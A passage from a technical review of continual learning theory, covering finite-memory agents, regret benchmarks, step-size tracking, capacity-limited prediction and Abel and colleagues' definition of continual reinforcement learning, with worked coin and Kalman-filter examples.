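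The same limits apply when the agent chooses what to observe. In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, Cover and Hellman (1970) study an agent that knows two reward distributions but not which option has which. Suppose again that the coins' biases are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent with two memory states can stay with a coin after heads and switch after tails. It spends 2/3 of its time on the better coin and earns 0.6 per toss, so its regret stays at 0.1 per toss. If it waits for three tails in a row before switching, it needs six states and its regret falls to 0.045. Waiting for ten in a row takes twenty states and reduces regret to 0.0005.

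### Clocks

All of these limits assume that the update rule stays the same. If the rule can change with time, a machine with very little memory can do much more. According to Berg and colleagues, Cover described a machine that has four memory states and a changing rule, and its probability of error goes to zero. *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter of a Coin* (Hirschler and Cover, 1975) describes a machine with eight memory states that tests whether a coin's bias is a rational number. With probability 1, it makes only finitely many mistakes, unless the bias belongs to a negligible set of irrational numbers.

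These machines must keep track of the time, which takes unlimited memory. Berg and colleagues say this is why Hellman and Cover studied fixed rules. Chandrasekaran (1970) objected more generally in *Finite-memory hypothesis testing* that some published solutions contained hidden elements that use up memory.

The objection also applies to the monograph's definition of capacity, because the clock doesn't count toward an entropy limit. With a clock and 3 bits, an agent can have vanishing regret in the bit-flipping example. In round $L$ it watches $2^L$ stretches of $L$ steps each, and if any stretch is all flips, it concludes that $p$ is above 1/2. It then watches another $2^L$ stretches, and if any has no flips, it concludes that $p$ is below 1/2. If $p = 0.6$, the expected number of stretches with only flips is $1.2^L$, which grows with $L$, while the expected number with no flips is $0.8^L$,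 which shrinks, so the agent eventually settles on the right answer. Apart from the time, it stores only the last bit, its current conclusion, and whether the current stretch is still unbroken.

| Agent | Average share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeats the last bit (2 memory states) | 0.500 |
| Best fixed rule with 2 memory states | 0.552 |
| Stores the last two bits (4 memory states) | 0.667 |
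| Stores the last bit and a four-position counter of flips (8 memory states) | up to 0.731 |
| Has 3 bits and a clock | approaches 0.750 |
| Benchmark that knows $p$ | 0.750 |

An agent without a clock cannot match the benchmark here with any finite number of memory states, because Hellman and Cover's limit is positive for every $m$. If capacity is measured by entropy, regret persists with 1 bit but not with 3. Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that capacity limits cause persistent regret is therefore better supported for a limit on memory states than for the entropy limit they use.

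### Tracking in a stationary environment

Designers often let a learning algorithm take smaller and smaller steps so that it converges. An algorithm that tracks keeps adjusting at full speed. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) argue in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking can be useful even when the environment doesn't change. They construct a simple stationary task, the Black and White problem, on which tracking can do better than any algorithm that converges. They also show an advantage for tracking in a program that learns to play Go, a much larger problem.

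The flipping bit, which Kumar and colleagues liken to an example in that paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose that $p = 0.05$, so that long runs of zeros alternate with long runs of ones. A learner stores one number $w$ as its prediction of the next bit, and after each observation it makes the update

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(O_{t+1} - w).$$

If the step size $\alpha$ shrinks like $1/t$, $w$ converges to the long-run average of 1/2, and the mean squared error is 0.25, the lowest possible for any constant $w$. With a constant step size of 0.1, the error is 0.139. With a step size of 1, $w$ always equals the last bit, and the error is 0.05. The flip probability never changes, but the best value of $w$ depends on the current run of identical bits.

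A learner with room for two numbers can stop adjusting. It keeps one prediction to use after a zero and another to use after a one. These converge to 0.05 and 0.95, and the error is 0.0475, slightly less than the tracking learner's. So tracking is worthwhile because the small learner's memory is limited. Tracking also requires nearby observations to resemble one another. If $p$ were 1/2, the last bit would not help predict the next one, and a step size of 1 would double the error from 0.25 to 0.5.

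In a third experiment, Sutton and colleagues let an algorithm called IDBD choose the step size from experience. This had a large long-term effect on the Black and White problem but only a small effect on a comparable problem where the learner could converge. The difference may be because a poor step size increases error mainly at the start for a learner that converges, but on every step for one that has to keep tracking the flipping bit.

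Kumar and colleagues give a more practical example, in which electricity prices follow one pattern in one season and another in the other. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a network with room for only one does better if it relearns the current pattern each season. In terms of rate-distortion theory, predicting prices well over the whole year may require far more information than the agent can hold, though predicting them well for the next few weeks may not.

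### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this idea the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is larger than any agent in it, so an agent may be unable to represent the best fixed solution and should keep adapting an approximate one. Because the hypothesis is about the problems agents actually face, a theorist who wants to use it needs a formal setting in which the world is always too big for the agent.

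Researchers can limit an agent's capacity by hand. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger!* that such limits can be arbitrary, that the entropy of an agent's state is difficult to measure or enforce outside simple examples, and that a fixed limit rules out improving an agent by making it larger. They instead place the agent inside its environment, which limits its capacity.

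Their environment is a process that can run any computer program, and each small part of it changes according to the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts. Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, is an example. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour two steps ahead requires knowing the five-by-five block around it, and the block grows with each additional step.

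An agent in such a world is a pattern in finitely many cells. Some cells hold its inputs, some its outputs and the rest its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world influences the internal state only through the inputs, the agent faces an ordinary partially observable decision process, in which it sees only part of the state. An internal state of $n$ black or white cells has at most $2^n$ values, so the agent can't produce every behaviour. A larger agent can produce more, but the grid is infinite, so it always has room for something larger.

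The agent also needs a goal that rewards continued learning. The proposed goal is interactivity, which uses the algorithmic complexity $\mathbb{K}(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. If $b_{t:t+T-1}$ is the agent's sequence of inputs and outputs over the next $T$ steps and $b_{0:t-1}$ is its past, then

$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(b_{t:t+T-1}) - \mathbb{K}(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

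An agent that always outputs 0 has low interactivity because a short program can print all its future outputs. An agent that outputs random bits also has low interactivity, because its past doesn't help to predict them. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that more capacity allows more interactivity. They also suggest that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, but call this thesis speculative.

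One difficulty for that thesis is an agent that stores a random string of 1,000 bits and repeats it forever. This agent never adapts to anything, yet it has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits, because its future is complex on its own but easy to predict from its past.

Algorithmic complexity can't be computed in general, so the paper replaces it with prediction error. The agent learns to predict its own future inputs and outputs, and its score is how much larger the error would be if the predictor stopped learning now. The paper proves a second theorem, that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal under this score. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning scores zero.

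In the experiments, the agent sees only its own actions, so it has to keep behaving in ways it can't yet predict but can learn to. Policies built from deep networks with the common ReLU activation soon collapsed and produced actions without predictable structure. Deep networks with only linear layers kept up their scores by producing slowly changing waves. Making these networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot. Because the task contains no outside world, the results can't show that the size of the world makes continued learning necessary, though the task may be a useful test of learning algorithms.

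Placing the agent inside the environment explains why its memory is finite, but not why that memory would be too small for an ordinary reward function. If the reward depends only on two coins with biases of 0.7 and 0.4, an agent with twenty memory states would gain almost nothing from more memory, however large the rest of the world is. The big world hypothesis must therefore also assume that the rewards people care about depend on more of the world than an agent can store.

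### Choosing a benchmark that a small agent can match

A defender of the usual regret analysis could reply that a small agent's regret is permanent only because the benchmark is unfair. The analyst could choose a simpler learning target or limit the benchmark to what the agent's capacity allows.

A simpler target removes the regret. If the benchmark in the bit-flipping example knows only the last bit and the prior, it is right half the time, and the best agent with two memory states has a regret of about $-0.05$. But this comparison does not show that it is possible to be right 75% of the time.

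Limiting the benchmark's capacity can mean two things. The analyst can pick the rule with two memory states that does best on average over the prior. An agent that uses the same rule then has no regret, but the designer can work out this rule before the agent sees any data, so the comparison doesn't measure learning. Alternatively, the analyst can pick the best rule with two memory states separately for each $p$. Depending on $p$, this rule either repeats the last bit or predicts its opposite. The benchmark then averages 0.75, so the agent's regret is still 0.198. This benchmark has no more memory than the agent, but its rule is chosen with knowledge of $p$, which takes up none of that memory.

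The reply is stronger when a small target is good enough. With the two coins, the target is just which coin is better, a single bit, and few designers would care about a permanent regret of 0.0005 per toss. In *Multiple Hypothesis Testing by Finite Memory Algorithms*, Yakowitz proves more generally that a machine with finite memory can distinguish any given finite set of probabilities to any desired accuracy. If the designer can give the machine enough memory to reach an acceptable error, the remaining regret makes little practical difference.

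The choice of benchmark matters more when the agent is too small to store any fixed solution that performs well. For the learner that stores a single number $w$, the natural benchmark of equal capacity is the best constant $w$, which has an error of 0.25. A learner that converges to 1/2 has vanishing regret against this benchmark, even though it could reduce its error to 0.05 by continuing to adjust $w$.

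## What can be proved when the environment is known

Kumar and colleagues state their main objective without a benchmark, which avoids the difficulty of choosing one for a small agent. They take the rule $\rho$ as given and ask which agent earns the most reward with a limited amount of computation.

### Reward under a limit on computation

The objective in Kumar and colleagues is

$$\max_\pi \ \bar r_\pi \quad \text{subject to a limit on computation per step},$$

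where $\bar r_\pi$ is the average reward. They leave the form of the limit open because the scarce resource varies. It may be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors. In most of their analysis, a single processor can carry out a fixed number of operations per step.

For an agent that predicts electricity prices with a neural network, the limit might be a weekly training budget. Companies commonly train a new network from scratch every month on the last twelve months of data. This wastes the computation that went into earlier networks, and the agent never learns anything that takes more than a year of data to discover. Another design is better under the objective if it predicts more accurately on the same budget.

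The problem remains hard even though $\rho$ is known. Suppose someone replaces a coin with some fixed probability before each toss. To predict the next toss exactly, an agent must consider every time the current coin could have arrived and weigh each possibility by the evidence. The number of possibilities grows by one with each toss, so an agent with fixed computing resources must eventually merge or drop some of them.

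Choosing which information to drop is a large search problem. An agent with two coins and 10 memory states needs an action for each state, and a next state for each combination of state and result. That gives $2^{10} \times 10^{20}$, or about $10^{23}$, possible agents, even without counting those that use random numbers. The choices also depend on one another, because information is worth storing only if later updates preserve it and later actions use it.

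### Missing information and poor inference

More can be proved when the agent only makes predictions. Suppose again that the agent predicts each label $Y_{t+1}$ and that log loss determines its reward. Three predictions matter here:

- $P^*_t$ is the best prediction from the whole history $H_t$.
- $\tilde P_t$ is the best prediction from the agent state $U_t$, the summary that the agent keeps.
- $P_t$ is the prediction that the agent actually makes.

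The agent's expected shortfall against $P^*_t$ splits into two parts when we add and subtract the expected reward of $\tilde P_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P^*_t(Y_{t+1})}{P_t(Y_{t+1})}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P^*_t(Y_{t+1})}{\tilde P_t(Y_{t+1})}\right]}_{\text{informational error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\tilde P_t(Y_{t+1})}{P_t(Y_{t+1})}\right]}_{\text{inferential error}}.$$

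Each part is an expected KL divergence, so neither can be negative. The first measures what the agent loses because its state lacks information, and the second measures what it loses by using its state badly.

The informational error is also a conditional mutual information. The expected log loss of $\tilde P_t$ is $\mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1} \mid U_t)$, and that of $P^*_t$ is $\mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1} \mid H_t)$. Someone who has the whole history learns nothing more about the next label from the agent state, so the second entropy equals $\mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1} \mid U_t, H_t)$. The difference is

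$$\mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1} \mid U_t) - \mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1} \mid U_t, H_t) = \mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1}; H_t \mid U_t),$$

which is the useful information in the history that the state lacks.

For example, suppose an agent has seen two tosses of a coin with a uniformly random bias and remembers only the second. (The calculations for this example, here and below, are not in the monograph.) After two heads, the best prediction for the probability of a third is 3/4, but an agent that remembers only one head can do no better than 2/3. Averaged over all histories, the informational error is 0.031 nats. If the agent is also overconfident and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the side it remembers, it adds an inferential error of 0.201 nats. More memory would help this agent little until it made better use of what it already remembers.

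Capacity limits how much an agent can improve on a prediction made without any data. Kumar and colleagues show that the best prediction from the state reduces expected log loss by

$$\mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1}; U_t) \le \mathbb{H}(U_t),$$

so an agent with a capacity of $C$ nats gains at most $C$ nats per prediction. The actual gain can be much smaller. The remembered toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats but provides only 0.057 nats about the next one. The bound is also uninformative for labels with only two possible values once the agent has one bit of capacity, because no prediction of such a label can gain more than 0.69 nats.

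### Forgetting and failing to learn

Researchers who train neural networks on a series of tasks often describe a conflict between keeping what has been learned (stability) and taking in new information easily (plasticity). Kumar and colleagues express the failure of each in terms of the informational error. An agent forgets when an update to its state drops useful information. Its "implasticity" is its failure to take in useful information from a new observation.

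To separate the two, they go back through the updates one at a time. Let $k$ be the number of steps since an update, and let $H_{j:t}$ be the observations from step $j$ to step $t$. If the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$\mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1}; H_t \mid U_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Big( \underbrace{\mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1}; U_{t-k-1} \mid U_{t-k}, H_{t-k:t})}_{\text{forgetting at lag } k} + \underbrace{\mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid U_{t-k}, H_{t-k+1:t})}_{\text{implasticity at lag } k} \Big).$$

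Both terms are conditional on the later observations, so an agent loses nothing by forgetting information that it will receive again before it needs it. For example, a scheduling assistant can safely forget a meeting's time if a reminder comes before anyone asks about it. Forgetting information that never becomes useful again also does no harm. Many experiments on continual learning instead test how well an agent still performs its old tasks, even if those tasks will never return.

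The table applies the formula to three agents that have seen two tosses of the coin. All three remembered the first toss after seeing it, but they differ in what they remembered after the second.

| What the agent keeps | Informational error (nats) | Forgetting | Implasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second toss | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0 |
| The first toss | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Whether the two tosses match | 0.087 | 0 | 0.087 |

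The first two agents do equally badly for opposite reasons. The third shows a weakness in how the formula divides the error. Knowing only that the tosses match doesn't help this agent predict the next one, but adding either toss would restore all the missing information. Because the new observation comes first in the formula, the whole error counts as implasticity. The chain rule also allows the opposite order, in which the whole error would count as forgetting. The division between the two causes is therefore partly a convention, although the total error is well defined.

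*Context Channel Capacity* (2026), a later paper on forgetting, also uses information theory. It treats learning a series of tasks as coding with limited capacity, where the learner has access only to the current task's data and its own previous parameters.

### Tracking a drifting value

An appendix to the monograph gives an example in which the agent knows everything about how its environment works but must keep learning. A hidden value $\theta_t$, such as a room's temperature relative to its average, drifts over time, and the agent sees noisy measurements of it:

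$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\theta_t + Z_{t+1}, \qquad O_{t+1} = \theta_{t+1} + W_{t+1}.$$

The drift $Z$ and the noise $W$ are independent normal variables with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The agent keeps an estimate $\mu_t$ of the hidden value, predicts that the next measurement will be $0.9\mu_t$, and then corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$\mu_{t+1} = 0.9\,\mu_t + \alpha\,(O_{t+1} - 0.9\,\mu_t).$$

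To find the best step size, let $p$ be the long-run variance of $\theta_{t+1} - 0.9\mu_t$, the error in predicting the hidden value. The error in predicting the measurement also includes noise with variance 1, so its variance is $p + 1$. The agent should correct its estimate by the share of this variance that comes from the hidden value, so

$$\alpha = \frac{p}{p+1}.$$

After this correction, the estimate has an error variance of $p/(p+1)$. By the next step, the factor of 0.9 has multiplied that variance by 0.81, and the drift has added 0.25. In the long run, $p$ must therefore satisfy

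$$p = 0.81\,\frac{p}{p+1} + 0.25, \quad\text{or}\quad p^2 - 0.06p - 0.25 = 0.$$

The positive solution is $p \approx 0.531$, which gives a best step size of about 0.35 and a mean squared prediction error of about 1.53. Kumar and colleagues also found 0.35 in simulations, averaging over 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps.

| Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 0 | 2.32 |
| Step size 0.1 | 1.75 |
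| Step size 0.35 | 1.53 |
| Step size 1 | 2.06 |
| Knows the current value $\theta_t$ | 1.25 |
| Knows the next value $\theta_{t+1}$ | 1.00 |

With the best step size, the agent predicts as well as any predictor could from the entire history. Its rule is then the long-run form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden values from noisy measurements. Its error is still 0.28 higher than that of a predictor that knows the current value, and 0.53 higher than that of one that knows the next value, but neither gap means the agent is making a mistake. If it reduced its step size towards zero, its estimate would shrink to 0 and its error would rise to 2.32.

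### Step size and capacity

The tracking agent stores a single number, but storing that number exactly can take unlimited memory. With unlimited precision, the agent never forgets in the monograph's sense, because anyone who knows the latest measurement and the new estimate can calculate the old estimate.

Kumar and colleagues model limited precision by adding random noise to every update. They use a slightly different rule,

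$$U_{t+1} = U_t + \alpha\,(O_{t+1} - U_t) + Q_{t+1},$$

where the noise $Q$ stands for rounding. They measure capacity by $\mathbb{I}(U_t; H_t)$, the information that the state keeps about the history, because the entropy of a state with normal noise is infinite. For each step size, they add just enough noise to keep this quantity at the limit $C$.

The best step size is provably the same for every memory capacity $C$. At this step size, the noiseless state contains everything in the history that helps predict the next measurement. A noisy state can share at most $C$ nats of information with this noiseless state, and the agent reaches that maximum by tracking the noiseless state and adding noise. A smaller memory therefore makes predictions worse but doesn't change how much weight the agent should give to new data.

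In the example above, the best step size for this rule is about 0.41, compared with 0.35 for the earlier rule, because the earlier rule also multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 at every step. The old estimate keeps a weight of $0.9 \times 0.653 \approx 0.588$ under the earlier rule and $1 - 0.412 = 0.588$ under this one, so both agents give past measurements the same relative weights.

The result depends on holding capacity fixed. If the amount of noise per update is fixed instead, the best step size rises with the noise, because a larger step makes old rounding errors fade faster.

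The step size still has to suit the environment. Kumar and colleagues consider hidden values with a variance of 1 and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their formula gives a best step size of 0.59 when the hidden value keeps 90% of its level from one step to the next, 0.47 when it keeps 95% and 0.25 when it keeps 99%. The agent should therefore average over a longer period when the value changes more slowly. In their plots for a capacity of 2 nats, as the step size increases, forgetting mostly rises and implasticity mostly falls.

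An agent that doesn't know how persistent the value is could learn its step size from experience. Kumar and colleagues adapt the IDBD algorithm to do this, and in a simulation it finds the best step size for the given capacity. However, the adapted algorithm's formula for the rounding noise depends on the persistence. They suggest that the agent might not need the formula, because a physical memory would impose its own rounding. They acknowledge that their analysis ignores the memory needed to store the step size.

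### The best use of a limited memory

The monograph's theorem on step sizes covers only agents that use this particular update rule. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, look for the best agent of any kind. Van Roy is an author of both works. The agent again knows how the hidden values drift and how noisy the measurements are, and its state may retain at most $B$ nats about the history. (The paper gives $B$ in bits, but its formulas require nats.)

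They first solve an easier problem, in which the agent can compute its state from the whole history at every step. Let $\bar\theta_t$ be the best estimate of a single hidden value from the whole history. The best estimate within the capacity is

$$\hat\theta_t = (1 - e^{-2B})\,\bar\theta_t + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent and normal. With one bit of capacity, the agent multiplies the full estimate by 0.75 and adds noise. In the long run, its mean squared error is

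$$M + e^{-2B}(\Sigma - M).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the variance of the hidden value and $M$ is the error of an agent with unlimited capacity. The difference $\Sigma - M$ is the most that the full history can reduce the agent's error, and each additional bit of capacity removes three quarters of the agent's remaining error above $M$.

A real agent must compute its new state from the old state and the latest measurement, so noise in the old state carries over into the new one. Wen and colleagues show that for a single hidden value, the carried-over noise never exceeds the amount the formula allows. The agent can add fresh noise to make up the difference, so updating step by step does not increase the error. The noisy tracking rule with the best step size reaches the same error, so no other rule could improve on it at that capacity.

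For the drifting value above, $\Sigma \approx 1.316$ and $M \approx 0.347$. The resulting errors in predicting the next measurement are:

| Capacity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 2.32 |
| 1 bit | 1.73 |
| 2 bits | 1.58 |
| 3 bits | 1.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.53 |

The limit on information is more lenient than a limit on physical memory. A state with only two possible values cannot represent a normal variable as efficiently as the formula assumes, so an agent with such a state would have an error of at least 1.82 here, compared with 1.73 in the table. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is a relaxation, but argue that it approximates a hard limit well at large scale.

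They also ask how an agent should divide its memory among several hidden values that drift independently. It should assign each additional bit to the value with the most recoverable variance remaining. One of their examples has three groups of 100 values, and every value has a variance of 10.3. The agent measures the first group accurately, the second with much more noise and the third so weakly that noise hides most of the signal. The full history would explain a variance of about 10.2 per value in the first group, 7.8 in the second and 3.3 in the third. By their formula, the third group should get no memory until the total capacity exceeds about 145 bits, because the agent can hardly measure those values and so has little useful information about them to store.

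For hidden values that influence one another, Wen and colleagues give conditions under which step-by-step updating still carries no penalty, but they don't know whether those conditions are necessary. One difficulty is that updating a stored value may require a value the agent has chosen not to store. These results also don't cover exploration, since the agent's predictions don't affect what it observes.

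### When forgetting is harmless

Kumar and colleagues add simulations to their theorems. The first uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They make each task by scrambling the pixels in a different way and reassigning the labels, so that an image of a 3 might be labeled a 5. Every second task is the same one, and the tasks in between never repeat. Each task has 400 images, and 16 arrive per step.

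All the agents train a network with two hidden layers on the new images together with 16 stored examples. One agent can store a million examples and another 1,000. When tasks last 2,000 steps, long enough to see each image 80 times, the agent with the smaller store forgets the tasks that never return, but its average accuracy is similar to the other agent's. The experiment's design helps the smaller store, which holds a random sample of all past data. Half of that data comes from the recurring task, so about 500 of the 1,000 stored examples do too.

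A third agent erases its network and its stored examples after every task. This lowers its accuracy a lot when tasks last 2,000 steps, but only a little when they last 20,000, because relearning then takes up a small part of each task. If relearning took 500 steps, it would take up 25% of a short task and 2.5% of a long one.

Forgetting can even help a small network. Kumar and colleagues reduced the width of the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10, with tasks of 20,000 steps. As the networks shrank, the agent that erased everything began to outperform the one that kept everything. At a width of 10, the agent that kept everything became less accurate over time, as it grew less able to learn new tasks. However, the erasing agent was reset exactly when the task changed, whereas a deployed agent would usually have to detect the change itself. The experiments also used only three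 random seeds.

### Exploring for information that lasts

Exploration is worthwhile only if what the agent learns stays true for long enough. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the bandit that Liu and colleagues used to criticise dynamic regret, recast as two coins. The first has a known bias of 0.8, and the second always lands the same way until someone replaces it, which happens with probability $q$ per toss.

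If $q = 0.001$ and the second coin has just landed tails, the chance of heads on its next toss is only 0.0005. But someone will eventually replace it, and a good replacement can keep giving reward for a long time. The earlier formula for this bandit shows that the agent should try the second coin again about 125 steps after it last landed tails, which gives an average reward of 0.894. If $q = 0.999$, the agent should never try it. When $q$ is unknown, the agent benefits from learning it, because $q$ determines whether learning about the second coin is worthwhile.

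A second experiment compares Thompson sampling with predictive sampling, which gives less weight to information that will soon be out of date. The mean rewards of two options drift around 0 with a variance of 1, and each observed reward includes noise with the same variance. Both agents know these facts and choose the option with the larger random draw.

The agents differ in how widely their draws vary. If the agent's belief about an option has a variance of 1, Thompson sampling draws with a variance of 1, however fast the means drift. Predictive sampling uses a variance of 0.56 when the mean keeps 90% of its level per step, 0.13 when it keeps 50%, and 0.005 when it keeps 10%. It therefore explores less when information would soon be out of date. Over 200 steps, it earned more than Thompson sampling in every case, and its lead was larger when the means changed faster.

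### Delayed rewards and extra predictions

In the third case study, actions also affect which state comes next. The environment has 10 states and 3 actions, and the agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal state. At each step, each state-action pair has a small chance of getting new transition probabilities.

The agent uses a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the discounted future reward of each action in each state. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Kumar and colleagues add a small bonus to every estimate at every step to encourage exploration. The agent corrects the estimates for the actions it takes, while the estimates for neglected actions keep rising until it tries them again.

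The researchers searched for the best settings in two environments that change at different rates. The best bonus was larger in the faster-changing environment, but the best step size was 0.2 in both. They found the step-size result somewhat surprising and did not explain it. It may not hold more widely, since only two environments were tested.

In a final experiment, the agent has to predict one binary label but can also see 99 others. The first label and nine of the others depend on the same drifting value, and the remaining 90 are irrelevant. An agent that learns which labels are relevant eventually predicts as well as one that is told, and better than one that ignores the extra labels. But it needs roughly 100 times as much computation per step as the agent that ignores them. The experiment shows that the extra labels contain useful information, but not that learning from them is the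 best way to use a fixed amount of computation.

### Bad performance that average reward ignores

A finite period of bad performance does not affect average reward. Kumar and colleagues call this a limitation and mention a stricter criterion, Blackwell optimality, that avoids it. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises discounted reward for every discount factor close enough to 1. Early losses count under this criterion because discounting never reduces their weight to zero.

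However, they suspect that continual learning rarely needs a second criterion, for two reasons. First, slow learning does lower average reward when the environment keeps changing, as with the replaced coins. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that performs badly only once, at the start.

Their second reason addresses that case. An agent might take action 1 for its first 10,000 steps, whatever it observes, and then behave like an optimal agent of the same capacity. To stop on time, it must count the steps, so it needs at least 10,000 memory states that it never uses again. A better agent could use those states. If more capacity always increases average reward, the agent with the bad start can't be optimal.

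Kumar and colleagues present this as an intuition, without a formal proof, and it gives a designer little protection. A memory of 1,000 bits has about $10^{301}$ possible states, so wasting 10,000 of them may reduce average reward by an amount too small to detect. An agent can also start badly without counting every step. Suppose action 1 tosses a fair coin, and the agent keeps choosing it until 13 heads come up in a row. This takes 16,382 tosses on average but only 13 memory states. The assumption that more capacity always helps also fails in some environments. For example, memory is useless if someone replaces both coins before every toss.

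A designer who cares about how an agent performs in its first year needs an objective that gives weight to the rewards from that year. Average reward is a better objective when the agent will run for much longer than it takes to learn.

### Optimal policies that nobody can compute

A designer can rarely find the policy that maximises average reward under a limit on computation. Kumar and colleagues expect exact solutions to be intractable even for simple environments. They argue that the objective is still useful for comparing agents, because it combines separate goals, such as remembering old tasks and learning new ones quickly, into a single score. They also use it to explain why methods such as Q-learning and Thompson sampling are popular even though they are not optimal, since they earn a lot of reward for the computation they use.

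The comparison still requires a specific limit, because an agent that stores many past examples may do well under a limit on arithmetic but badly under a limit on memory. The monograph doesn't specify the limit, so it doesn't give a single ranking of agents.

Researchers also have to estimate average reward from finite runs. Kumar and colleagues tune each agent on one sequence of data, reset it, and measure its average reward on new sequences. This prevents an agent from scoring well just because its settings suit one sequence, but it can't reveal problems that appear after the runs end. In the swimming-robot experiment by Elelimy and colleagues, for example, a designer who had stopped the runs early would have missed the later failures.

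## Defining an agent that never stops learning

Kumar and colleagues rank agents by reward, which doesn't show whether the best agent is still learning. They define a policy to include the agent's learning, so the policy never changes, even while the agent learns. To say that an agent has stopped learning, a theorist therefore needs some simpler behaviour for it to settle into. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) has the analyst choose a set of simple behaviours in advance.

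### The definition

An agent $\lambda$ is again any map from histories to action probabilities, and the environment $e$ plays the role of Kumar and colleagues' $\rho$. Performance $v(\lambda, e)$ is any bounded statistic of the rewards, such as average or discounted reward. A reinforcement learning problem consists of $e$, $v$ and a set $\Lambda$ of agents available to the designer. The best agents are

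$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e).$$

An agent basis $\Lambda_B$ is any non-empty set of agents. With two coins, it might contain "always toss coin 1" and "always toss coin 2". With a neural network, each setting of the weights can be a base agent.

A learning rule $\sigma$ picks a base agent for every history. The basis generates $\Lambda$ if, for every agent $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$, some learning rule satisfies

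$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

for every history $h$ that can occur when $\lambda$ acts in $e$. On the right-hand side, the rule uses $h$ to pick a base agent, and that base agent then chooses an action given $h$. For the network, gradient descent is a learning rule that picks new weights after each observation.

An agent reaches the basis if, after some history $h$ that can occur, it behaves exactly like one base agent $\lambda_B$ in every possible future:

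$$\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh') \quad \text{for every continuation } h' \text{ that can occur}.$$

One such history is enough, however unlikely. An agent learns continually if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. Given a basis within $\Lambda$ that generates $\Lambda$, a problem is an instance of continual reinforcement learning relative to that basis if none of the best agents ever reaches it.

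### Two coins and two fixed choices

Suppose the basis contains the two fixed choices, $\Lambda$ contains every agent that picks a coin by a deterministic rule, performance is average reward, and the biases are permanently 0.7 and 0.4. (The coin calculations in this section are not in the papers.) An agent that tosses each coin ten times, then always tosses whichever landed heads more often, reaches the basis after 20 tosses. The problem is not continual, because "always toss coin 1" is one of the best agents and is in the basis.

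Now suppose that one coin has two heads and the other has two tails. Coin 1 starts as the two-headed coin, but before every toss someone swaps the coins with probability 0.01. Each result reveals which coin has two heads, so the best rule is to stay after heads and switch after tails. This rule earns 0.99 per toss, while either fixed choice earns 0.5. An agent that eventually settled on one coin would earn only 0.5 per toss from then on and could not be among the best, so this is a continual problem relative to the two fixed choices.

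If the analyst adds the stay-or-switch rule to the basis, the coins and the best agent's actions stay the same. But that agent is now a base agent, so it reaches the basis from the start and the problem is no longer continual.

A changing environment isn't sufficient either. If the swap probability is 1/2, the last result doesn't help predict the next one, and every agent earns 0.5. Agents that always choose the same coin are then among the best, even though the better coin changes half the time.

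### One fixed environment

In the definition, $e$ is given rather than drawn from a prior, so the environment is known in the sense used so far. Abel and colleagues mention a set of environments only as a possible extension.

A designer who has a prior can use the definition by averaging over the prior to get a single rule, but this can change whether a problem counts as continual. For example, an agent might repeatedly choose which of two coins to toss, where the coins have fixed biases drawn uniformly at random. For any particular pair of biases, tossing the better coin forever is optimal, so the problem is not continual. If $e$ is the averaged rule, however, some chance always remains that the other coin is better. An agent that settled on one coin after any finite history would lose some average reward, so the best agents keep checking both at ever longer intervals. The problem then counts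 as continual, although the coins never change.

Whether the best agent stops learning also depends on the performance measure. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe option with a reward of 0.45 and a coin with a uniformly random bias. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best agent gives up on the coin for good if the first two tosses land tails, so it reaches the basis of fixed choices. Under average reward, giving up on the coin for good is never optimal.

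| Problem | Performance | Basis | Continual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent biases of 0.7 and 0.4 | Average reward | Two fixed choices | No |
| Coins swapped with probability 0.01 | Average reward | Two fixed choices | Yes |
| Coins swapped with probability 0.01 | Average reward | Fixed choices plus stay-or-switch | No |
| Coins swapped with probability 1/2 | Average reward | Two fixed choices | No |
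| Permanent coins, averaged over the prior | Average reward | Two fixed choices | Yes |
| Safe option or coin, averaged over the prior | Average reward | Two fixed choices | Yes |
| Safe option or coin, averaged over the prior | Discounted, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Two fixed choices | No |

### The main theorems

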